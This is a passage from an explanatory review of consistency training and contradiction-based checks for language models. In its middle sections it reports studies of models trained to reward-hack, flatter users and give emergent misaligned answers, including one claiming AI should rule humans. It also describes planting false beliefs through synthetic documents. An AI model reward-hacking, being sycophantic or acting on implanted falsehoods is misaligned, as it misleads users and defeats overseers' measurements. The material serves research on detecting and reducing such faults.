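| On the model's own statements that it judged likely | 80.0% |
| On statements, implications and contradictions, without step 4 | 77.5% |
| The full method | 83.5% |

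Step 4 clearly helped, since the score fell six percentage points without it. But the model got more than two-thirds of the improvement from training only on its own likely statements, and the remaining difference was within the margin of error. This training also accounted for most of the reduction in contradictions. On pairs of claims that could not both be true, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland, the untrained model accepted both 34.4% of the time. Training on its own statements lowered this to 20.4%, and adding implications and contradictions lowered it only to 19.2%.

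The benefit was clearer when developers supplied new facts. After ordinary training on ten facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions that required combining one of them with something else. After deductive closure training, it answered 30.0% correctly. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. In another test, the model learned who celebrities' parents were and then had to name the child of a given parent. It answered 2.2% of these questions correctly after ordinary training and 48.3% after deductive closure training, but deductive closure training also lowered its accuracy at naming a celebrity's parent from 95.3% to 87.9%.

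Some of the supposed implications were guesses. For example, the model inferred that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was born in Finland when given the new fact that he was associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish relative of baseball. Only about a third of the implications checked in this test strictly followed from the new fact.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a model can become more accurate by training on its own output, though the proof covers a simplified version of the method that skips step 4. Suppose the model's starting statements are right 80% of the time, and it answers some question correctly 60% of the time. If giving it a correct related statement raises that to at least 75%, training cannot make it less accurate on that question. Even if wrong statements always led to wrong answers, it would still be right at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time.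 If only half the starting statements were right, a correct one would have to double the model's chance of answering correctly. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly in subjects where the model is often wrong.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that several ways of improving a model without outside answers, including debate between models, all optimize for the set of answers that is jointly most probable across all contexts. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* uses a simpler method, which asks a model the same problem many times and trains it to prefer the answer it gives most often. On a set of logic puzzles, this training put Llama 3 8B ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B.

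### The case for it, and what its advocates concede

A developer who only grades replies one at a time has to hope that better answers will also bring fewer faults such as sycophancy. Pres and colleagues think this is becoming less likely, because developers have used most of the easily available text and the faults persist. Training on how answers relate to each other gets more out of the data developers already have.

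They also argue that it is much easier to tell whether two answers conflict than to write the right one. Chua and colleagues give some evidence for this. They read GPT-3.5's answers to hard exam questions that they couldn't answer, and found that in 27.2% of cases the model had followed a misleading cue and justified the result with coherent reasoning. A human rater might well have rewarded those answers. Consistency training, which doesn't require knowing the right answers, reduced the share to 15.1%.

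One set of tools could also deal with many faults. Pres and colleagues compare this with instruction tuning, which taught models to follow kinds of instructions they hadn't been trained on. They hope that training models on some consistency relations will lead them to satisfy others. Experiments so far support this only in part, since the benefits carried over to many misleading cues but not to paraphrases, and some carried over to the wrong situations.

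Pres and colleagues concede that a model can score well on consistency without being useful, since one that answers every question with "I can't be sure" never contradicts itself. They therefore want developers either to reward helpful and specific answers alongside consistency, or to apply consistency training at the end and limit how far the model may drift.

A model may also become too rigid. After Chua and colleagues' training, GPT-3.5's accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, presumably because it had learned to ignore such mistakes. Pres and colleagues' framework can require different answers where they are appropriate, such as one answer about buying beer for users in Germany and another for users in the United States, but someone has to think of each exception and write it down. Pres and colleagues say it is still an open question how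 often such training makes models harmfully rigid.

That leads to the objection that the approach only moves the difficulty from choosing the right answers to choosing the right constraints. Pres and colleagues reply that constraints are easier to specify, and that a language model can do much of the judging. But their own example shows how easily a constraint can go wrong. Their rule requires the model to give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. Both statements about Meiji are false, since Japan has had later emperors and the Meiji era came after the feudal period, so a model that correctly rejected both would score −1. Akyürek and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because it only forbids the model from accepting both.

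## Does this training spread single errors across many answers?

When a model answers the same question correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others, training for agreement has to replace one answer with the other. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each in ten contexts. It answers 700 of them correctly in 90% of contexts and the other 300 correctly in only 30%, so its average accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. If training then makes the model give its majority answer to each question in every context, accuracy falls to 70%, and the model gets those 300 questions wrong in all ten contexts.

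The training corrects 700 of the model's 10,000 answers and makes 900 correct ones wrong. Average accuracy therefore falls by only two percentage points, but the number of facts that the model gets wrong in all ten contexts rises steeply. If its answers in different contexts were independent, only about eight facts would have been wrong in all ten before the training.

### When agreement helps

Small changes in the starting numbers can reverse the result:

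| Facts with a right majority | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90% | 30% | 72% | 70% |
| 800 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 80% |
| 700 | 80% | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| 700 | 90% | 10% | 66% | 70% |
| 700 | 99% | 45% | 82.8% | 70% |

Agreement removes minority answers, so on yes-or-no questions it raises accuracy only if more of those answers are wrong than right. It does well when the model makes many slips on facts it mostly knows, or when it already gets the rest wrong nearly every time. The last row is the worst case because that model made almost no slips and answered the other 300 questions correctly nearly half the time.

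Training for agreement is less likely to spread an error when a question has many possible answers. If a model gives the right date of a battle 30% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers evenly over ten wrong dates, each wrong date gets 7%. The right date is then the most common answer, and training for agreement would make the model give it every time. This fails if most of the wrong answers are the same date, as they might be when a misconception is popular.

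A trusted source can also change the result. Suppose a reference book supplies the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and the training copies those answers to every context instead of the majority answers. On average, the majority answer is wrong for 30 of these questions, so accuracy after training is 73% instead of 70%. About 67 trusted answers would restore the original 72%. Training for agreement makes each trusted answer more valuable because it corrects the fact in all ten contexts. It also copies a bad source's errors to all ten, so a book that is right less than 70% of the time would be a worse guide than the model's majority answers.

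### Making bad habits consistent

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happens when the majority is bad. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained copies of them to have one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the tests it knows about.
- **Emergent misalignment.** After training on subtly risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
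- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.

This produced 108 faulty models. For most consistency methods, the researchers had a faulty model answer new prompts, used the method to turn its answers into pseudo-labels, trained the model on those labels and measured the fault again. They report 602 runs, but the counts in their statistical tests total 682.

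Two of the seven methods are copying the answer to a clean prompt and matching activations, which the previous section described. The other five produce pseudo-labels in these ways:

- The model writes three answers and keeps the one it assigned the highest average probability.
- The model produces three answers by different ways of choosing words, and a separate small model picks the best.
- The model answers in plain form, step by step and as structured data. The plain answer survives only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
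- The model writes a draft and then an improved version.
- The model scores its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the answer with the score attached.

Only the third of these compares answers to differently worded requests. The others select or refine answers to a single prompt, so they are less like what Pres and colleagues recommend.

Africa and Mani also proved a condition under which selection can make a fault more common. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of *k* answers cannot reduce the fault on average, and neither can increasing *k*. If η never rises with the score, selection and a larger *k* cannot increase the fault on average. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. With three answers, an honest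 one is chosen only if all three are honest, which happens one time in eight, so 87.5% of the pseudo-labels are sycophantic.

The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often each fault appeared in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Negative values are improvements.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
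| Most confident of three answers | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Best of three differently produced answers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Agreement between formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Improved draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Self-scored answer | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| Copying answers | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Matching activations | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 | +9.5 |
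| Control: one answer, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Results varied widely between runs, so the researchers also counted the runs in which each fault became less common. Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%.

The largest improvements may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a clever hack. Models trained by copying answers or matching activations averaged 26% and 28%, respectively, on a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

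### What the control shows

In the control, each faulty model gave its single most likely answer to every prompt and then trained on those answers, with no step to compare or select them. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the benefit for these two faults therefore seems to come from training a model on its own output, whether or not the training selects for agreement.

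The measured scores support this. The probability of a fault usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, which left little difference to select on. On one model, training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among up to 16.

Sycophancy looks different, because the control left it almost unchanged on average while four of the five label-producing methods increased it. Africa and Mani conclude that selecting and refining answers contributes to the increase, but the evidence for this is thinner. Only the method that compares formats increased sycophancy significantly more than the control in direct comparisons. The control also used the most likely answer, whereas several of the other methods sampled answers at random. And the scores were about as uninformative for sycophancy as for the other faults, so it is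 hard to see how selecting by score could have caused much of the increase.

Sycophancy also increased when a separately trained reward model, rather than the model itself, chose among the answers. It rose in 18 of 20 runs, though by only 1.5 points on average.

The model's earlier training mattered more than most of these details. Across the five label-producing methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text. In the version already tuned to follow instructions, it fell by 0.2 points. This is reassuring because most people use tuned models, but the result comes from one small model, and developers might apply consistency training before tuning.

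### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani explain their results by how stable each fault is. Sycophancy is a single strategy that works on almost any prompt, so sycophantic answers agree with one another and training reinforces them. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to raise a count. Those answers disagree, so training for agreement tends to remove them. An 8-billion-parameter model's pseudo-labels differed from a 70-billion-parameter model's on the same prompts about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

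This fits the majority calculation, with the prevailing behavior in place of the prevailing answer. But the comparison is between two models rather than between one model's answers in different contexts. The sycophancy prompts also all used the same kind of arithmetic, so the answers might have looked alike anyway.

In the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, the label-producing methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten, by 22 points. The researchers suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the habit stable. That is plausible, but it means nobody could have predicted whether the methods would increase or reduce a fault just from knowing which fault it was. They would have had to measure how stable the fault was in that model.

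Stability may also explain why Irpan and colleagues found that the same two methods, copying answers and matching activations, reduced sycophancy. Their training copied the models' answers to clean prompts, which were usually honest, while the training in this experiment copied answers from models that were often already sycophantic.

All of this concerns behaviors rather than factual errors. A model that tells a user the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 may well be able to work out that it is 6. The experiment shows that training can entrench a habit, but not that a mistaken fact will spread from one context to others.

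### Making languages agree on facts

Research on multilingual models tests that more directly, because the same fact should hold in every language. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to give matching answers to translated questions, without marking which answer was right. For each possible answer, their method multiplies the original model's probability for that answer in one language by its probability for the translated answer in the other, then rescales the products to add up to 1. It then trains the model toward these combined probabilities.

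Take the question of Australia's capital, with Canberra and Sydney as the only options. These probabilities are invented:

| Canberra in English | Canberra in Swahili | Canberra after combining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

In the first row, the model leaned toward Sydney in Swahili but was unsure, so the confident English answer corrected it. In the second, the model was surer of Sydney in Swahili than of Canberra in English, so the mistake spread to English. The result therefore depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong, as well as on which answer is more common.

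On one general knowledge test, the model Qwen2.5-14B was much less certain when it was wrong. The entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.98 on questions it got wrong and 0.41 on those it got right. Liu and colleagues think this is why their method usually improves accuracy. They compared it with an earlier method that takes a vote across languages and trains the model on the winner. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on 12 languages:

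| Model | Combined probabilities: English | Combined probabilities: other languages | Majority vote: English | Majority vote: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.0 | +9.6 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.9 | +2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.4 | +1.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 | +7.6 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Both methods made the models more consistent, but voting often made them less accurate, perhaps because a vote gives a guess as much weight as a confident answer. The benefits of combining probabilities also carried over to new subjects. After Qwen2.5-14B trained on high school microeconomics questions, its accuracy on college mathematics rose by 12.4 points in other languages and fell by only 0.4 in English.

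### Right answers that turned wrong

The results were worse when one language was much weaker. Liu and colleagues paired English with Swahili, in which the original model was often close to guessing. They tried three ways of weighting the two languages. With equal weights, the model's accuracy fell more in English than it rose in Swahili.

| Weighting | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy | English answers changed | Swahili answers changed |
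|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors English | +3.3 | +4.2 | 19% | 54% |
| Equal | −4.8 | +2.3 | 27% | 50% |
| Favors Swahili | −11.7 | +0.2 | 34% | 45% |

The drops in English accuracy mean that the training introduced more errors than it corrected. Consistency improved under all three weightings, and it improved most under the two that made English worse. A developer choosing by consistency score alone would have picked one of those two. Liu and colleagues present the weighting as a way for developers to choose which language's answers change. But developers need to know beforehand which language is more reliable, and that requires some answers from outside the model.

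These averages do not show how many facts a model gets wrong in every language. von Rad and colleagues counted them on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They tested the method of Liu and colleagues, which uses no correct answers, along with two methods that do. One trains the model directly on the correct answer in each language. The other uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with a bonus when all 12 are correct. Converted to facts per 1,000, the results were:

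| Model and training | Right in all 12 languages | Wrong in all 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B, trained mostly on English** | 17 | 15 |
| Agreement, no correct answers | 64 | 41 |
| Trained on correct answers | 18 | 11 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 19 | 14 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, trained on many languages** | 53 | 17 |
| Agreement, no correct answers | 118 | 30 |
| Trained on correct answers | 87 | 15 |
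| Rewarded for correct answers | 77 | 17 |

Training for agreement without correct answers increased both the number of facts right everywhere and the number wrong everywhere, much as the majority calculation predicts. For Qwen, 65 more facts per 1,000 were right everywhere and 13 more were wrong everywhere, a ratio of five to one. For OLMo, which was less accurate outside English, the ratio was less than two to one. The methods that used correct answers did not increase the number of facts wrong everywhere, but they produced fewer facts right everywhere.

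The training spread some errors, but it also raised average accuracy by about 5 to 6 points for Qwen and 1 to 2 for OLMo. Many of the facts that became wrong in all 12 languages may already have been wrong in most of them. If so, the harm from spreading those errors depends more on whether someone needed the few answers that had been right than on how many answers are wrong.

### Rewarding the most common answer

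Test-time reinforcement learning applies the majority rule directly. A model answers a problem many times, a program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, and the model earns a reward whenever it gives that answer. The model then answers again, and the program takes a new vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a mistake can reinforce itself in this loop. If a wrong answer wins the first vote, the reward makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of problems on which a wrong answer wins also rises sharply with difficulty.

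Sampling more answers for a majority vote does not help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the chance of a right answer is γ below one half, a vote among *m* answers picks the wrong one with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²). For example, if the model is right 30% of the time, γ is 0.2 and a vote among 65 answers is wrong at least 99% of the time.

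In the example of 1,000 facts, more voting eventually makes the pseudo-labels worse:

| Answers in each vote | Expected share of right pseudo-labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% |
| 3 | 74.5% |
| 9 | 72.9% |
| No limit | 70.0% |

A majority vote among three answers removes most of the slips on facts the model knows, while on facts it doesn't know, the right answer still sometimes wins. A very large vote removes both the remaining slips and these occasional right answers. Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to tell from a model's answers which majorities are wrong, because a decisive majority looks reliable whether or not it is correct.

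Even so, when Wang and colleagues tested the standard version of the method on five small models and six sets of problems, it raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations. It lowered accuracy in four, and training collapsed in the other three. All seven failures involved models with at most 3 billion parameters. The largest measured drop was from 39.5% to 10.9%, on a set of mathematics questions.

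This training works partly because a wrong pseudo-label can still produce mostly right rewards. Suppose 64 answers to a problem include one wrong number 12 times, the right number 8 times and other wrong numbers 44 times. If the wrong number given 12 times becomes the pseudo-label, the program wrongly rewards those 12 answers and wrongly denies a reward to the 8 right ones. It correctly denies a reward to the other 44, so 69% of its decisions are right. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect. It cannot occur on a yes-or-no question, where a wrong pseudo-label makes every reward wrong. Success on mathematics problems with numerical answers is therefore weak evidence that the method is safe for simple factual claims.

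### What the average hides

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through this training. Overall, the models had reliably solved 44.5% of the problems from the start. They learned to solve another 0.7% from nothing, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%. The table shows results on a set of 500 mathematics problems:

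| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Problems that got worse | Problems learned from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's average accuracy rose by eight points, although it got worse on more than half the problems. On the problems where Llama ended up worse or never succeeded, the right answer received about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. The model rarely recovered a right answer after that.

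The comparison between the last two columns is somewhat unfair, because a problem counts as learned only if the model goes from failure to success, but counts as worse if accuracy merely drops. Most of the improvement came from problems the models could already solve some of the time, which neither column includes. Still, the results confirm that a rising average can hide many losses, and that a stronger model may have very few.

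*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a clear majority. This avoids promoting an answer that barely won, but it still rewards a wrong answer that wins easily. Lin and colleagues instead track how often the most common answer changes during training, and they reduce or suspend updates on problems that look at risk. For Llama, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

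Training on wrong majority answers can also help a model with other problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that incorrect majority votes still improve reasoning, although this kind of training tends to succeed early and collapse later. A model might learn a useful way to set out a calculation from a problem it got wrong. This is less likely with isolated facts, since learning the wrong capital of Australia teaches nothing useful about other capitals.

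### Looking for labels that fit together

Agreement can do better than a vote when it links different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization, which labels a whole set of claims as true or false without outside answers. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then repeats these steps:

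1. Pick a claim, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the other labels.
2. Look for pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to one sum both marked true. Change them to the best-scoring consistent combination.
3. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher. If the score is lower, sometimes keep it anyway, but do so less often as the search goes on.

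The score is *U* = α*P* − *I*, where *P* is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given the other labels, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α sets the weight of *P* relative to *I*. Without *I*, marking every claim true could produce a high score.

The resulting labels worked as well as correct ones for training a model to judge solutions to arithmetic word problems and answers to questions about common misconceptions. The second result matters here because a popular misconception is the kind of error a vote would be expected to spread. The method looks for a single idea, such as truth, that makes sense of all the labels, rather than simply copying the model's first answer to each question. It can also reverse earlier labels when a new one exposes a conflict.

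In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. It was about 80% accurate with these labels, the same as with correct ones, while people were 60% accurate. The researchers also used the method to help train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that version matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

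The method fails when the wanted idea is not one the model would naturally apply. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method's labels were no better than random guesses, because the model had no information about this preference.

A more worrying failure is that labels can be highly coherent yet consistently wrong in the same direction because they track the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested similar methods on political statements. When the prompt asked whether each statement was true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The paper suggests that sycophancy may be another prominent feature these methods pick up instead of truth.

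### How far one planted falsehood travels

Errors can also spread without training for agreement, because models generalize. One way to measure this is to introduce a single falsehood into a model and ask it about the consequences.

When engineers edit one fact in a model's weights, the facts that follow from it often don't change. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits for what they called ripple effects. For instance, if an edit makes a model answer that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also answer that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods usually changed the target fact but often missed such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

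Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that editing a model is a form of belief revision and has the same unsolved problems, including how to decide which other beliefs should change. They built a set of artificial facts for which they could calculate how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would respond to each edit, then compared a trained model with that reasoner. After the model learned a new statement, its beliefs about related statements did not change as the ideal reasoner's would.

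This failure makes true facts less useful, but it also limits how far false ones spread. Training for consistency weakens that limit. Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on the implications of new facts, some of them false, and it applied those facts to other questions far more often than after ordinary training. Because both kinds of training started with the same facts, this is the clearest case of a consistency objective spreading a falsehood to new questions.

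Ordinary training can achieve something similar with enough text. In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on many artificial documents that all treated a false claim as true. The claim often affected the models' answers to related questions, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it, and the models often stood by it when challenged. Prompts and direct edits to the weights did not implant claims as deeply. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, presumably because they conflicted with so much of what the model had already learned.

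The model's answers agreed with each other because the documents presented the same claim in many settings, and no part of that training rewarded the model for consistency. To show that a consistency objective spreads an error, researchers therefore need a comparison model trained on the same error for the same length of time, but without the objective.

Ordinary fine-tuning can spread a narrow fault to unrelated answers, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security class. The model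 seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

In the experiments by Africa and Mani, models that had learned to give risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to 18% of general questions on average. Because most answers were still aligned, the calculation at the start of this section implies that training for agreement should reduce misalignment, and it did in 72% of runs.

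## What can contradictions tell someone who checks an AI system?

A checker can catch a model making a mistake about valve V without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. If the model answers "open" to one user and "closed" to another, and the valve hasn't moved in between, at least one answer is wrong.

Counting contradictions also gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose a checker asks a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, and the answer changes on 120 of them. Each of those pairs contains a wrong answer, so the model made at least 120 errors in 2,000 answers, an error rate of at least 6%. The count gives no useful maximum, because the model may have been wrong in both wordings on any of the other 880 questions. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI judges that nobody can grade.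 If two judges give opposite verdicts on 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they can't both be right more than 80% of the time.

### How likely an error is to show up

Suppose a checker asks a model the same yes-or-no question in *k* contexts, and the model answers correctly with probability *q* in each, independently. The answers are all right with probability *q*^*k* and all wrong with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. Otherwise they disagree, so the checker sees a contradiction with probability 1 − *q*^*k* − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If the model is right 30% of the time and the checker uses five contexts, this is 1 − 0.002 − 0.168, or about 83%.

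| Chance of a right answer | 2 contexts | 5 contexts | 10 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 42% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate of disagreement is the same in the 90% and 10% rows, so it can't distinguish a model that usually gets a fact right from one that usually gets it wrong. This check never detects the error in the last row, because the model repeats it everywhere.

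Errors in different contexts are rarely independent, because the same weights produce every answer. With two contexts, the chance of a disagreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − ρ), where *q* is the chance that the model is right and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For a model that is right 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 halves the chance of a disagreement from 42% to 21%.

Adding more contexts may not make up for this. Suppose the model gives the same answer in every context on half of these questions, and answers the rest independently in each context. Checking five contexts would then reveal a disagreement 41% of the time, and no number of contexts could raise that above 50%. A checker would do better to look for contexts in which the model goes wrong for different reasons.

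*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found strong dependence of this kind in GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Most of the models' wrong answers were consistent, and 78% of those consistent errors were identical in every version of the question.

Even so, the contradictions were a good guide to where to look for errors. The model gave inconsistent answers on about 10% of the items. Its original answer was wrong on 34% of these, compared with 6% of the rest. Someone who reviewed only the inconsistent items would find 40% of the errors, four times as many as in a random tenth. In the other two-thirds of the inconsistent cases, the original answer was right and the mistake was presumably in the reply to a reworded version. A rule that discarded the original answer after every contradiction would therefore usually have discarded a correct one.

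### Testing systems that outperform their testers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using contradictions to test systems whose answers people can't grade. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. A beginner can't judge its evaluation of a difficult position, but can see that some pairs of positions must have the same value. For instance, if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position's value.

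Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless positions, then turned and reflected each one. Leela's ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black played Leela's recommended move, a blunder that let White force checkmate, the estimate fell to zero.

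They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail, then asked again after making the suspects' records clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about the right decision in each case, but hardly anyone would defend granting bail only when the record is worse.

Contradictions become harder to find as systems improve. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that the wording of a decision affected the most capable language models much less. Testers can compensate by searching for contradictions deliberately. A program that repeatedly altered chess positions to increase the discrepancy between ratings found up to nine times as many large failures as random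 sampling did. In a test on human rights cases, rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed a model's verdict, but rewording the fact that most influenced the model reversed half of its findings that no violation had occurred.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

We can't yet tell whether a forecast for 2035 is right, but we can check whether it conflicts with another forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks from the rules of probability. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another, the conditional check, requires the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens to equal the probability of both. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if the violation was at least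 as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions taken from prediction markets. Paleka and colleagues then compared several forecasters' violations with their errors on events whose outcomes were known. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked error perfectly:

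| Check | Prediction market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Probability of A and B together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question, other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The choice of check matters, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the two checks in the bottom rows with no knowledge of the subject. Some of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to do better at both forecasting and consistency. Paleka and colleagues also tested only a limited range of models.

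Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a stock's possible return on the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. Each question went into a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

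- 0.4000 that the return would fall in the second range.
- 0.3833 that it would fall in the third.
- 0.8167 that it would fall in one or the other.

The first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combination, and gain 0.0334 whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar divide this gain by the total staked on all three bets, which gives a score of about 0.011. They used a program to find the most profitable set of bets across all 14 answers, so their score covers every contradiction among them, not only those between selected pairs.

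Average scores ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (correlation 0.91). The method also worked for ten-year forecasts of returns, where no one could check the outcome. But a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would get a perfect consistency score.

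Repeating the same question would have revealed very little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its contradictions appeared only between different questions, and they almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once. A checker should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations, as different users would.

Other tests have found fewer problems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested already dealt reliably with outcomes that exclude or imply one another. There is also some evidence that models become more consistent as they become more accurate. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training a model on the outcomes of past events reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although it was not trained for consistency.

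### Catching invented answers

A language model that lacks the information to answer a question often produces something plausible, and may produce something different the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. For example, a model might correctly name the target of the drug sotorasib as the protein variant KRAS G12C on one attempt, and name G12D on the next. Their method looks for this variation in meaning:

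1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Use a language model to group the answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c*, and calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If the method estimates probabilities by counting answers, a six-to-four split between two meanings gives 0.67, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The checker can treat high scores as a warning.

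Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Between a right answer and a wrong one, it was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A version that measured variation in the exact wording was higher for the wrong answer 69% of the time.

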